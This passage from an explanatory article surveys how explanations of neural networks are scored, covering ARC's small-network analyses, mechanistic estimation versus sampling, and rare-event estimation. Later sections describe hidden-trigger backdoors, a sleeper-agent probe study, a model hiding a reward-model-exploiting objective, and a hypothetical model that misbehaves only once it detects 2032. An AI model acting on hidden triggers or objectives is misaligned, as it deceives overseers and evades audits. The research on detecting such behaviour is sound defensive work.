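ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and use different amounts of compute. Both were roughly as efficient as random sampling. ARC says that it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but that this is less clear than for the smaller one. This network has no obvious equivalent of the smaller network's two near-equalities, which gave a natural guess at how much training had to achieve. ARC again used what it had learned to build a better network by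 hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### Running maximums in the 432-parameter network

The largest of the three networks has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions instead of checking regions.

Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. They depend very little on the other neurons. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. On the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, they behave approximately like this:

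| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |

Neuron 2 is therefore the largest number before the latest one, and the two neurons together add up to the largest number so far. (Both statements count zero as one of the numbers.)

Three other neurons build on these. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number, which is 5 − 2 = 3 at the end of the sequence. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, so here it ignores the 5 and holds 3 − 2 = 1. Neuron 1 ignores the number before that. ARC calls these *leave-one-out maximums*. They help with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

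ARC then built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. This shows that the idea can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses it. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the handmade one. The trained network also makes nearly five times as many mistakes, and an explanation would have to predict them.

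The account of the five neurons is incomplete too. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and the account leaves out approximation errors that grow in the more complex neurons. Above all, ARC could not turn what it knew into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

Several people in the online discussion of AlgZoo tried to get further. One reader used a linear formula to predict the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 from three quantities: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fitted well, though less closely on some subsets. The reader described this as far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It covers a quarter of the neurons, and the formula comes from observed activations, not the weights.

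Another reader found that the network became 100% accurate when all the inputs except the two largest were set to zero. Zeroing the others makes the network much easier to analyse, because the same neurons tend to stay on for a given pair of positions, so several steps of the network reduce to a single matrix. But the mistakes must therefore depend on the other eight inputs, and an analysis that leaves them out can't account for the 95.3%.

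Hilton asked whether the reader could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. That would require deducing correlations from the weights, whereas the reader had observed them by running the network. The reader reported getting closer but did not produce such an estimate. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) still cited AlgZoo as evidence that it is hard to estimate the behaviour of even tiny trained networks from their weights.

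### Squared error against compute

ARC's open challenge for the 432-parameter network is to produce a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that is as good as random sampling for the same amount of compute. This doesn't require a full understanding of the network, but ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough.

Sampling means running the network on $N$ random inputs and counting the correct answers. At an accuracy of 95.3%, the mean squared error of this estimate is

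$$\frac{0.953\times 0.047}{N}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100,000 by about 0.07. A very crude mechanistic estimate, made before any analysis, would put the accuracy at 10% because there are ten positions to choose from. A good method should get closer to the truth as it uses more compute. Because an estimate for one network might be close by chance, ARC recommends averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, or over networks trained from different random seeds.

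ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that matching random sampling is always possible, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. For every architecture $M$, there should be a mechanistic estimator $G$. For every setting of the weights $\theta$, there should be an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a constant times the number of parameters, that helps the estimator. In the time it takes to run the network about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, the estimator should achieve

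$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. Without the extra input $c$, called the context, the explanation could just be the network's average output. The context requires the explanation to help answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and there are usually too many possible questions to list all the answers.

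"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC uses it to mean that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an argument leads to an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the first 100 inputs tested all give 1. If there are $2^n$ possible inputs, sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$. It may give a higher answer only if the explanation includes a reason why other inputs also give 1.

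ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no deeper reason. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can show that the other 90 bits don't matter, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it can presume that the rest are evenly split between 0 and 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of the error from sampling 512 inputs, a moderate improvement. ARC expects an estimator that can match sampling even in such cases to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

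The explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. It must also be possible to find the explanation, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that finds it while the network trains, using at most a constant multiple of the training time.

ARC now focuses more on squared error than on surprise accounting because it finds squared error easier to work with and more relevant to applications, especially estimating the probability of rare events. It also generally considers matching sampling easier than fully understanding a network. Before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, it had no particular standard for when an estimate was good enough, whereas anyone can test whether a method beats sampling. Surprise accounting also still lacks an agreed reference class, which squared error doesn't need.

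The two measures often agree. The explanation of the 10-parameter network did well on both, and a region-by-region explanation of a much deeper network would fail on both because it would need too many bits and too much compute.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's strategy is to start with untrained networks, whose weights are random, and then work out how to update the estimates at each step of training. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case.

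The main result so far is for MLPs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes *cumulant propagation*, which follows statistics such as means, variances and covariances through the network one layer at a time. If a neuron in the first layer adds 3 times one standard normal input to 4 times another independent one, the sum has a standard deviation of 5. We can then calculate the neuron's average output after a ReLU without running the network: it is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2. In later layers, the inputs are correlated and no longer normal, so the method also tracks higher-order statistics and drops those that affect the estimate too little to justify computing them.

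For networks of a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width, and the new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that in practice, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the compute for the same error. But it performs worse as the networks get deeper.

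Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, applied a similar idea to other random problems. One is estimating the probability that a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a set of random planes, which is also the probability that all the neurons in a random one-layer network are on. Their method multiplies in one condition at a time and simplifies the result after each step. It roughly matched or beat sampling on this problem and on counting the solutions to random logic formulas, but was further behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant.

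These results are progress on estimation, but they don't yet test the part of the principle about explanations. A network with random weights has no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation $\pi$. Training created the structure that made the 432-parameter network hard to analyse.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to find better methods for estimating a random MLP's average output from its weights within a fixed compute budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

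The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. In both phases, the budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

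*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that many of the strongest entries ran the network on inputs spread evenly over all directions. In one comparison, purely random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of evenly spread ones. A mechanistic entry that improved on cumulant propagation had nearly eight times the error of the evenly spread inputs.

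The census also compares a simple mechanistic method with random sampling at a much smaller budget, enough for about 512 runs at a width of 256. At the size used in the first phase, the two were about equally accurate. The mechanistic method stayed more accurate than sampling to greater depths in wider networks. Sampling improves with more inputs, so a method that matches it at 512 runs can be much less accurate than sampling at 65,000.

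The contest results therefore don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that there exists a mechanistic estimator that matches ordinary random sampling. Contestants could fail to find such an estimator in a few months even if it exists, and the methods that did best were improved versions of random sampling, which the principle doesn't require it to match. But the results are evidence against ARC's expectation about which algorithms would win, at least for deep networks of this width.

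Combining the two approaches can also reduce error. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that averaged a mechanistic estimate (weighted 75%) with a sampling estimate (weighted 25%). This reduced the error by about 25% compared with its baseline.

Comparing methods by error and compute also requires an accurate count of the compute. According to the census, one participant disclosed that the contest software counted only about half the arithmetic in one operation. No published technique could explain the accuracy of the top two entries, and the organizers removed them from the public rankings. In the second phase, the organizers required contestants to do all their computation through the software that counts it.

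### Trying to define "mechanistic" by performance

Testing evenly spread inputs can beat testing random ones, but it still relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. A contest that scores only error and compute can't exclude such methods, and without a formal definition of "mechanistic" it is hard to write a rule that does. ARC hoped to avoid the problem by proving a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than random sampling. Researchers, or AI systems, could then have looked for mechanistic estimators by searching for any estimator that beat sampling.

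The squared error of sampling is proportional to $1/N$ after $N$ samples, so its *cumulative squared error* grows without limit, like the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. ARC has found estimators that do this for several problems, including random logic formulas.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026) that such a speedup is not always possible. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample just as they were about to publish, and they verified it in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves the version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up values, and it means the main version, which counts computation, is very likely false.

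Even without the counterexample, beating sampling would not have been a reliable sign that an estimator is mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues note that methods using evenly spread inputs often achieve the same speedup without being mechanistic. They still sometimes find the speedup a useful target to give AI systems, but they have stopped prioritizing this line of research.

They see the counterexample as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to match sampling, not beat it. They consider it a strategic mistake to have spent about a person-year on the work, because AI systems would probably soon be able to solve such a well-defined problem anyway. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

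## Rare behaviours that average scores cannot see

Nearly all scores for explanations are averages over tokens or inputs, so a very rare behaviour barely affects them, however bad it is.

Suppose a language model does something unusual on one token in a million, and an explanation misses it completely. Each time, the explanation gives the correct token about a millionth of the probability the model gives it, which adds 20 bits to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002 bits. If the ablation baseline's loss is 10 bits higher than the intact model's, loss recovered falls by 0.0002 percentage points, for example from 98.2% to 98.1998%.

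Even this tiny drop often doesn't appear. A behaviour that occurs on one token in a million has about an 88% chance of never occurring in the 128,000 tokens that *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used to measure the loss.

Description length adds up errors instead of averaging them, but a rare behaviour still barely changes the total. Over a billion tokens, the missed behaviour adds 20,000 bits to the corrections. An SAE that needs 704 bits per token to list its active features uses 704 billion bits on the same text, about 35 million times as many. As with the bioweapon feature, describing the behaviour would be worthwhile if the text were long enough, but only if the behaviour occurs in it.

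Rare behaviours matter partly because people use these models so much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues note that models may answer billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day. A rare behaviour can also become common when the inputs change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives this as the main reason to study very small probabilities.

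### Good on average, wrong on some inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations that fit a model on familiar inputs also fit it on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, such as `([]{})`, with 20 bracket types nested at most ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. The researchers then simplified the second attention layer with a common interpretability method, keeping only the few directions that best capture its queries and keys.

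The simplified model, with only four directions left, made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The simplified model seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original needed for harder strings.

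Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket and matched the original model well even on unfamiliar patterns. But on strings with deeper nesting than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time, so anyone relying on the simplification would have overestimated the original model.

A similar problem appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was especially large for words that had appeared earlier in the code. With one head simplified, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for these words in Java and as few as 61% in another language. That head appears to be an induction head, so a simplified account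 of it can miss much of what it does on unfamiliar text.

The unfamiliar inputs in these experiments were missing from the data used to fit the simplifications, but they weren't rare, since the researchers built whole test sets from them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting on more varied data might close some of the gaps, though that would require knowing which kinds of input to add.

An explanation can also fail on inputs that look completely ordinary. To find such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts each. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit for sentences about Mary and John. Another completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1694 to 16", with a number above 94. The third predicts which parameter of a Python function its documentation should describe next. They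 ran the circuit on one prompt in each pair and used the other for resample ablation. The table shows the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's:

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Function parameters | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

In one of the worst cases, the prompt described Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house, then Jacob giving someone a necklace. The model correctly predicted "Stephen" as the recipient, while the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". Seven of the ten worst prompts listed for this circuit involve a kiss or a necklace, though these were only two of the eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not trace the mechanism.

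In these pairs, both prompts had the same object and place. When the researchers allowed any two prompts to be paired, the average for the Mary and John circuit rose to 5.15 and the largest value to 14.64. This test is harsher but reasonable, because the published explanation does not depend on the object or the place.

The circuit for years held up much better, so large failures aren't inevitable. With this kind of test, about 1,000 independent samples are enough for a good upper bound on the 99th percentile, and about 31,000 for the 99.9th, but both are far too few to find a failure on one input in a billion. Worst-case proofs can cover every input in a given range, but so far only for small networks or small ranges.

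### Finding planted behaviours

The researchers in these experiments knew how to produce the inputs they wanted to test, but when a model has a hidden behaviour, people may not know which inputs trigger it. One way to study this problem is to plant such a behaviour and see whether interpretability tools can detect it.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that behaved normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without using any examples of the trigger, they built a linear probe from the models' activations on contrasting answers to general questions, such as "yes" and "no" to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe distinguished prompts on which the model would misbehave from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

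This is an impressive result for a monitor that runs while people use the model. However, the probe responds when the trigger is present, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have found the behaviour beforehand from ordinary inputs. The researchers also cautioned that the way they planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all identified the objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and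 read its answers, did not identify the objective.

The result shows that access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to the success, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The objective also often affected answers to everyday requests. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. An objective that affects one answer in a billion would leave much less evidence to find.

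### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

One can try to estimate the probability of rare failures directly, rather than relying on a good average score to rule them out. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem *low probability estimation*. Given a distribution of inputs and an event, such as the model producing a certain output, the task is to estimate the event's probability when it is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs.

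Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that the models rarely ranked first, at rates between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to the compute of roughly 100,000 model runs, so random sampling would usually find no examples. To learn the true probabilities, they ran the models on about a billion inputs, which is possible only because the models are small.

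They compared two families of methods. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. For example, suppose the event happens only when two particular tokens appear, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The event then has a probability of one in 100 million. If we change the distribution so that each token appears half the time, the event occurs in a quarter of the runs. Each occurrence counts only as

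$$\left(\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/2}\right)^2 = 4\times10^{-8},$$

and a quarter of this is $10^{-8}$, the correct answer. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find out which tokens to make more common.

*Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs and estimates how often its activations would reach values that produce the rare output. The best version splits each final activation into two parts, the component along a direction related to the target token and the rest. It then pairs every first part with every second part. With 100,000 runs, this gives 10 billion pairs, and a sorting method avoids checking them one at a time. If the output requires an unusual value of each part, and each value occurs in 10 of the 100,000 runs, then 100 of the 10 billion pairs produce the output, and the estimated probability is $10^{-8}$.

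That estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent. The method first transforms the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling gave the best results. Activation extrapolation was less accurate, but still better than random sampling. This is a little disappointing for interpretability, because importance sampling searches for inputs and does not require an explanation of the model. However, Hilton notes that the activation method used only the last layer, and hopes that better methods would make much more use of earlier layers.

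Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and so returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them because their loss function is undefined at zero. The adjustment used the true probabilities, which would not be available for a real model.

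Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss that can score an estimate of zero. They also introduced a new way of searching the activations, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on for nine steps, the final event has a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the activations that passed and generates more by making small random changes to them. These changes are meant to keep the activations realistic, but this depends on a fitted approximation of what real activations look like.

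Which method did best depended on how the researchers weighted the errors. Suppose the true probability is $q$ and the estimate is $p$. Wu and Hilton's loss is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Under losses like this, activation extrapolation, which tends to overestimate, could beat the new method. When both kinds of error counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. For a safety audit, where missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, activation extrapolation may be the better choice.

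### Three conditions at once

An explanation could help much more when a rare event depends on several conditions. Hilton imagines a model that checks every input for signs that it is 2032, and behaves well unless it detects them. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to write documents that could pass as coming from 2032. But someone looking inside the model might find three neurons that respond to different signs, such as the president's name, and notice that the model would misbehave if all three were active.

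Suppose a behaviour occurs only when three neurons are active together, and each is active on one test input in a million, independently of the others. All three are active on one input in $10^{18}$, so seeing the behaviour once would take about $10^{18}$ samples. But about 3 million samples give a 95% chance of seeing a given neuron active at least once. Someone who knows this structure can therefore estimate each neuron's probability of being active separately and multiply the three.

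The estimate of $10^{-18}$ is useful because it is much higher than it would be for a model without this mechanism, so developers could use it to select against the mechanism. It does not measure how often the model would misbehave in practice, because in the real 2032 all three conditions might hold on nearly every input.

Finding the relevant structure is the hard part. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that ordinary SAEs may not learn the features that matter on catastrophic inputs, because their training data is unlikely to contain any such inputs. ARC designed a variant whose loss one can calculate over a whole distribution, including inputs too rare to sample, but that loss is still an average. A feature for lethality might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical activations, so learning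 it would barely reduce the loss. ARC regards finding a loss more sensitive to such features as a major open question.

Estimating one layer at a time can also discard information about how the model computed something. In one of ARC's examples, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that cannot follow the function treats each answer as an independent coin toss and estimates that they agree half the time.

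Hilton suggested two ways to use surprise accounting for rare events. The first is to sample the model, find the best explanation for why a bad behaviour occurs less than once in a million inputs, and calculate how likely the behaviour is according to that explanation. The Boolean circuit shows how this might work. The 23-bit explanation is probably also the best explanation of why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it implies that the circuit always does.

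His other suggestion resembles fine-tuning. Researchers would first find an explanation for the model's average loss, which should cover much of its general behaviour, and then adjust that explanation using an objective that focuses on the rare event. This addresses the averaging problem because the second objective wouldn't give almost all its weight to ordinary text. But someone still has to specify the event, and the adjustment can only work if the general explanation contains enough of the relevant structure. ARC's more recent work on matching sampling has mostly concerned simpler networks, so this idea remains untested on language models.

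### Whether dangerous machinery leaves traces

Average scores might be more sensitive to rare catastrophic behaviour than its small weight in the average suggests. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to recognize an opportunity, make a plan and carry it out, which requires many more internal mechanisms than choosing one odd token. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to stumble into, so a model that takes them even very rarely must sometimes do so deliberately. If some of these mechanisms also run on ordinary inputs, an explanation that covers nearly everything the model does on those inputs might include them.

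Hilton's imaginary model runs its check on every input, but the answer is almost always no. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on the one input in a million where the answer is yes, and 0 on all others. Its variance is about 0.0001. If the activations have a total variance of 1,000, leaving the feature out lowers explained variance by only 0.00001 percentage points.

The details that the model checks, such as names and dates, vary much more. But the model also needs them to understand ordinary text, so finding features for them would not seem suspicious. The same is true of the ability to plan or write code. The only part specific to the dangerous behaviour might be a few connections that use these abilities when the check succeeds. Those connections would be present in the weights, but an explanation that missed them would score almost as well.

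ARC expects deliberate catastrophes to be so much more likely than accidental ones that a rough estimate could tell them apart. If an accidental catastrophe required 20 unrelated features to be active at once, each with probability 1 in 100, its probability would be $10^{-40}$. A model that deliberately causes harm might mistake a test for real use, and cause harm, on one input in a trillion, a probability of $10^{-12}$. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million and still distinguish the two. But if the estimator treats the 20 features as unrelated even when they work together, it will give $10^{-40}$ for both models.

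*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a formal version of this problem as a game. An attacker starts with a function and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. A defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it is. The defender can inspect the whole function.

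With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the *VC dimension* of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. So, surprisingly, rarer changes are easier to detect here. A function that differs from a normal one on very few inputs has to be unusual, so the defender can learn normal functions from random examples and check whether they agree on the suspicious input.

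For some functions, the defender can do this just by looking at the mechanism. A *decision tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. When all inputs are equally likely, each answer reached after 30 different questions applies to about one input in a billion. If the tree has 1,000 possible answers, at most about one random input in a million needs 30 or more questions, so an input that does is a likely trigger. The defender can see this by counting the questions the tree asks about that input, but an average over ordinary inputs would not show it.

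Other cases leave no such obvious trace. Christiano and colleagues give an example of two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. Looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of values would not reveal that input, because every gate in the altered formula receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defender might still detect the input by looking for a better description of the whole formula.

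Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that, for general circuits of realistic size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing in the worst case at telling whether a suspicious input triggers altered behaviour. Auditing a model in advance is harder, because the auditor doesn't have the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues also cite an earlier result that, without such an input, some altered models can't be efficiently distinguished from normal ones, even with full access to the weights.

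These theorems rule out a guarantee that the machinery will leave detectable traces, but they don't show that ordinary training would hide it. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but that a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense. Unlike the attacker in the game, a deceptive model doesn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which makes detection harder. However, developers can observe the whole training process, which could make detection easier, just as knowing the secret key would let a defender easily detect the trigger in the cryptographic construction. The Alignment Research Center's plan to update its estimates throughout training would use this advantage.

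## What the yardsticks share and where they disagree

The yardsticks differ in what counts as "nothing explained", whether they penalize longer explanations, how they treat errors, and what researchers have to compute.

| Yardstick | "Nothing explained" | Charge for complexity | Errors | What to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution completeness | Output on a baseline input | None | Exact sum for each input | Gradients along a path, or outputs with features missing |
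| Concept completeness | Random guessing | None | Average | Accuracy of a trained decoder |
| Explained variance | Average activation | None | Average | Reconstruction errors |
| Loss recovered | Ablated activations | None | Average | Three runs on the same text |
| Causal scrubbing | Shuffled labels or unrelated text | None | Average | Runs with many swapped activations |
| Circuit faithfulness | Fully ablated model, or no preference between answers | None, but papers usually give the circuit's size | Average | Runs with the rest of the model ablated |
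| Attribution-graph scores | All influence comes from error nodes | None | Weighted sum within one prompt | Edge weights and a matrix inverse |
| Description length | Data sent without a hypothesis | Bits | Sum | Code lengths |
| Compact proofs | No guarantee | Proof length | Worst case | A bound from the weights |
| Surprise accounting | Outputs treated as random | Bits | Sum | Surprise of each check and of what remains |
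| Error against compute | No better than random sampling | Compute, plus a cap on length | Average over questions or networks | An estimate from the weights |

The scores that are easiest to calculate for a large language model do not penalize complex explanations, and most of them are averages. Proofs, surprise accounting and mechanistic estimates have so far covered only small networks or narrow sets of inputs.

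A score can be read as a share of the whole only if both ends of its scale are fixed. Loss recovered has a clear top, the intact model, but an arbitrary bottom. Surprise accounting has a target, the bits of optimization, but nobody has measured that number for a trained network. Description length has no target. We therefore can't infer a score on one scale from a score of 90% on another.

### Three explanations of one network

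Take an invented network with 11 weights. It reads a number from 0 to 1,023 as ten binary digits and says whether the number is a multiple of 32. It does this by checking that the last five digits are all 0, and it is always right. Here are three explanations of it:

- The *lookup table* lists the network's answer for each of the 1,024 numbers.
- The *constant predictor* gives every number a 1 in 32 chance of a "yes".
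- The *true mechanism* states which digits the network checks.

To calculate loss recovered, suppose that the ablated network says "yes" to everything and gives "no" a probability of only 1/1,024. It then loses 10 bits on each of the 992 numbers that aren't multiples of 32, or 9.7 bits on average. The constant predictor loses only

$$\tfrac{1}{32}\log_2 32 + \tfrac{31}{32}\log_2\tfrac{32}{31} \approx 0.20 \text{ bits},$$

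so it recovers 98% of the loss without looking at the input.

Stating the lookup table takes one bit per answer. The constant predictor takes 10 bits to state the proportion and about 205 to correct the predictions. Stating the true mechanism takes $10\log_2 3 \approx 16$ bits, because there are three options for each of the 10 digits: it must be 0, it must be 1 or it doesn't matter.

| Yardstick | Lookup table | Constant predictor | True mechanism |
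|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution completeness | Holds for all numbers | Holds for 992 of 1,024 | Holds for all numbers |
| Concept completeness | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Loss recovered | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Explained variance (of the output) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Causal scrubbing, circuit and graph scores | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Description length | 1,024 bits | 215 bits | 16 bits |
| Surprise accounting | 1,024 bits | 215 bits | 16 bits |
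| Compact proof | Exact, but needs 1,024 runs | No guarantee | Exact, in a few steps |
| Error against compute | Too long to qualify | Exact only for the overall average | Exact |

For causal scrubbing, circuits and graphs, the lookup table corresponds to treating the whole network as one unexamined step.

The yardsticks that don't penalize complexity can't distinguish the lookup table from the true mechanism. With a real network, they would tend to score the table higher, because the table is exact and accounts of real mechanisms are approximate. For example, the most detailed account of the parenthesis checker recovered only 72% of the loss.

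Loss recovered and concept completeness also give too high a score to a constant predictor, because their zero points are much worse than a sensible guess that ignores the input. Explained variance avoids this problem by setting its zero at a constant prediction. Researchers could easily fix the other measures by reporting the best constant guess's score next to the explanation's.

Counting bits ranks the explanations sensibly here only because there are enough inputs. On a test set of 50 numbers, the constant predictor would take slightly fewer bits on average than the true mechanism. Surprise accounting also has a problem when researchers replace the unknown bits of optimization with an upper bound. At 32 bits each, the 11 weights take 352 bits, so this bound rules out the lookup table but not the constant predictor.

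An estimator's error for a given amount of compute depends on the question. The constant predictor gets the network's average output exactly right, which is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires an estimator to answer randomly chosen questions. Suppose we fix the last five digits and want the average output over the other five. The answer is always 0 or 1, so a single random sample gives it exactly, while the constant predictor still gives 1/32.

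Another way to reject the lookup table is to compare the steps inside the explanation with those inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which also requires the intermediate activations to match. The lookup table fails the second test because it has no intermediate steps. An account in which the network divides by 32 and checks the remainder would also fail, even though that account is short and always gives the right answer.

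Adding a general penalty for complexity is harder than it sounds. *Evaluating Explanations* lists three measures of simplicity and warns that they can rank explanations differently. In this example they do:

- *Parsimony* counts the things an explanation refers to. It favours the lookup table if the table counts as one thing and each of the five digits as another.
- *Conciseness*, the description length, favours the true mechanism.
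- *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, hardly separates them, because a very short program can print the table.

### What each safety claim can tolerate

A residual is tolerable if its possible effect on the claim is bounded and the bound is small enough. Let $Q$ be the quantity that the claim is about, such as accuracy, $Q_E$ the value that the explanation implies, and $\tau$ the limit in the claim. If $Q_E$ is on the safe side of the limit, the condition is

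$$\text{largest possible effect of the residual on } Q \;<\; |\tau - Q_E|.$$

This condition doesn't include the residual's share of the variance or the loss. Two hypothetical residuals show why. A *rare residual* is active on only one input in 10,000, but on that input it could make the model do anything. A *broad residual* is active on every input and holds 40% of the variance, but it can never change the difference between two logits by more than 1.

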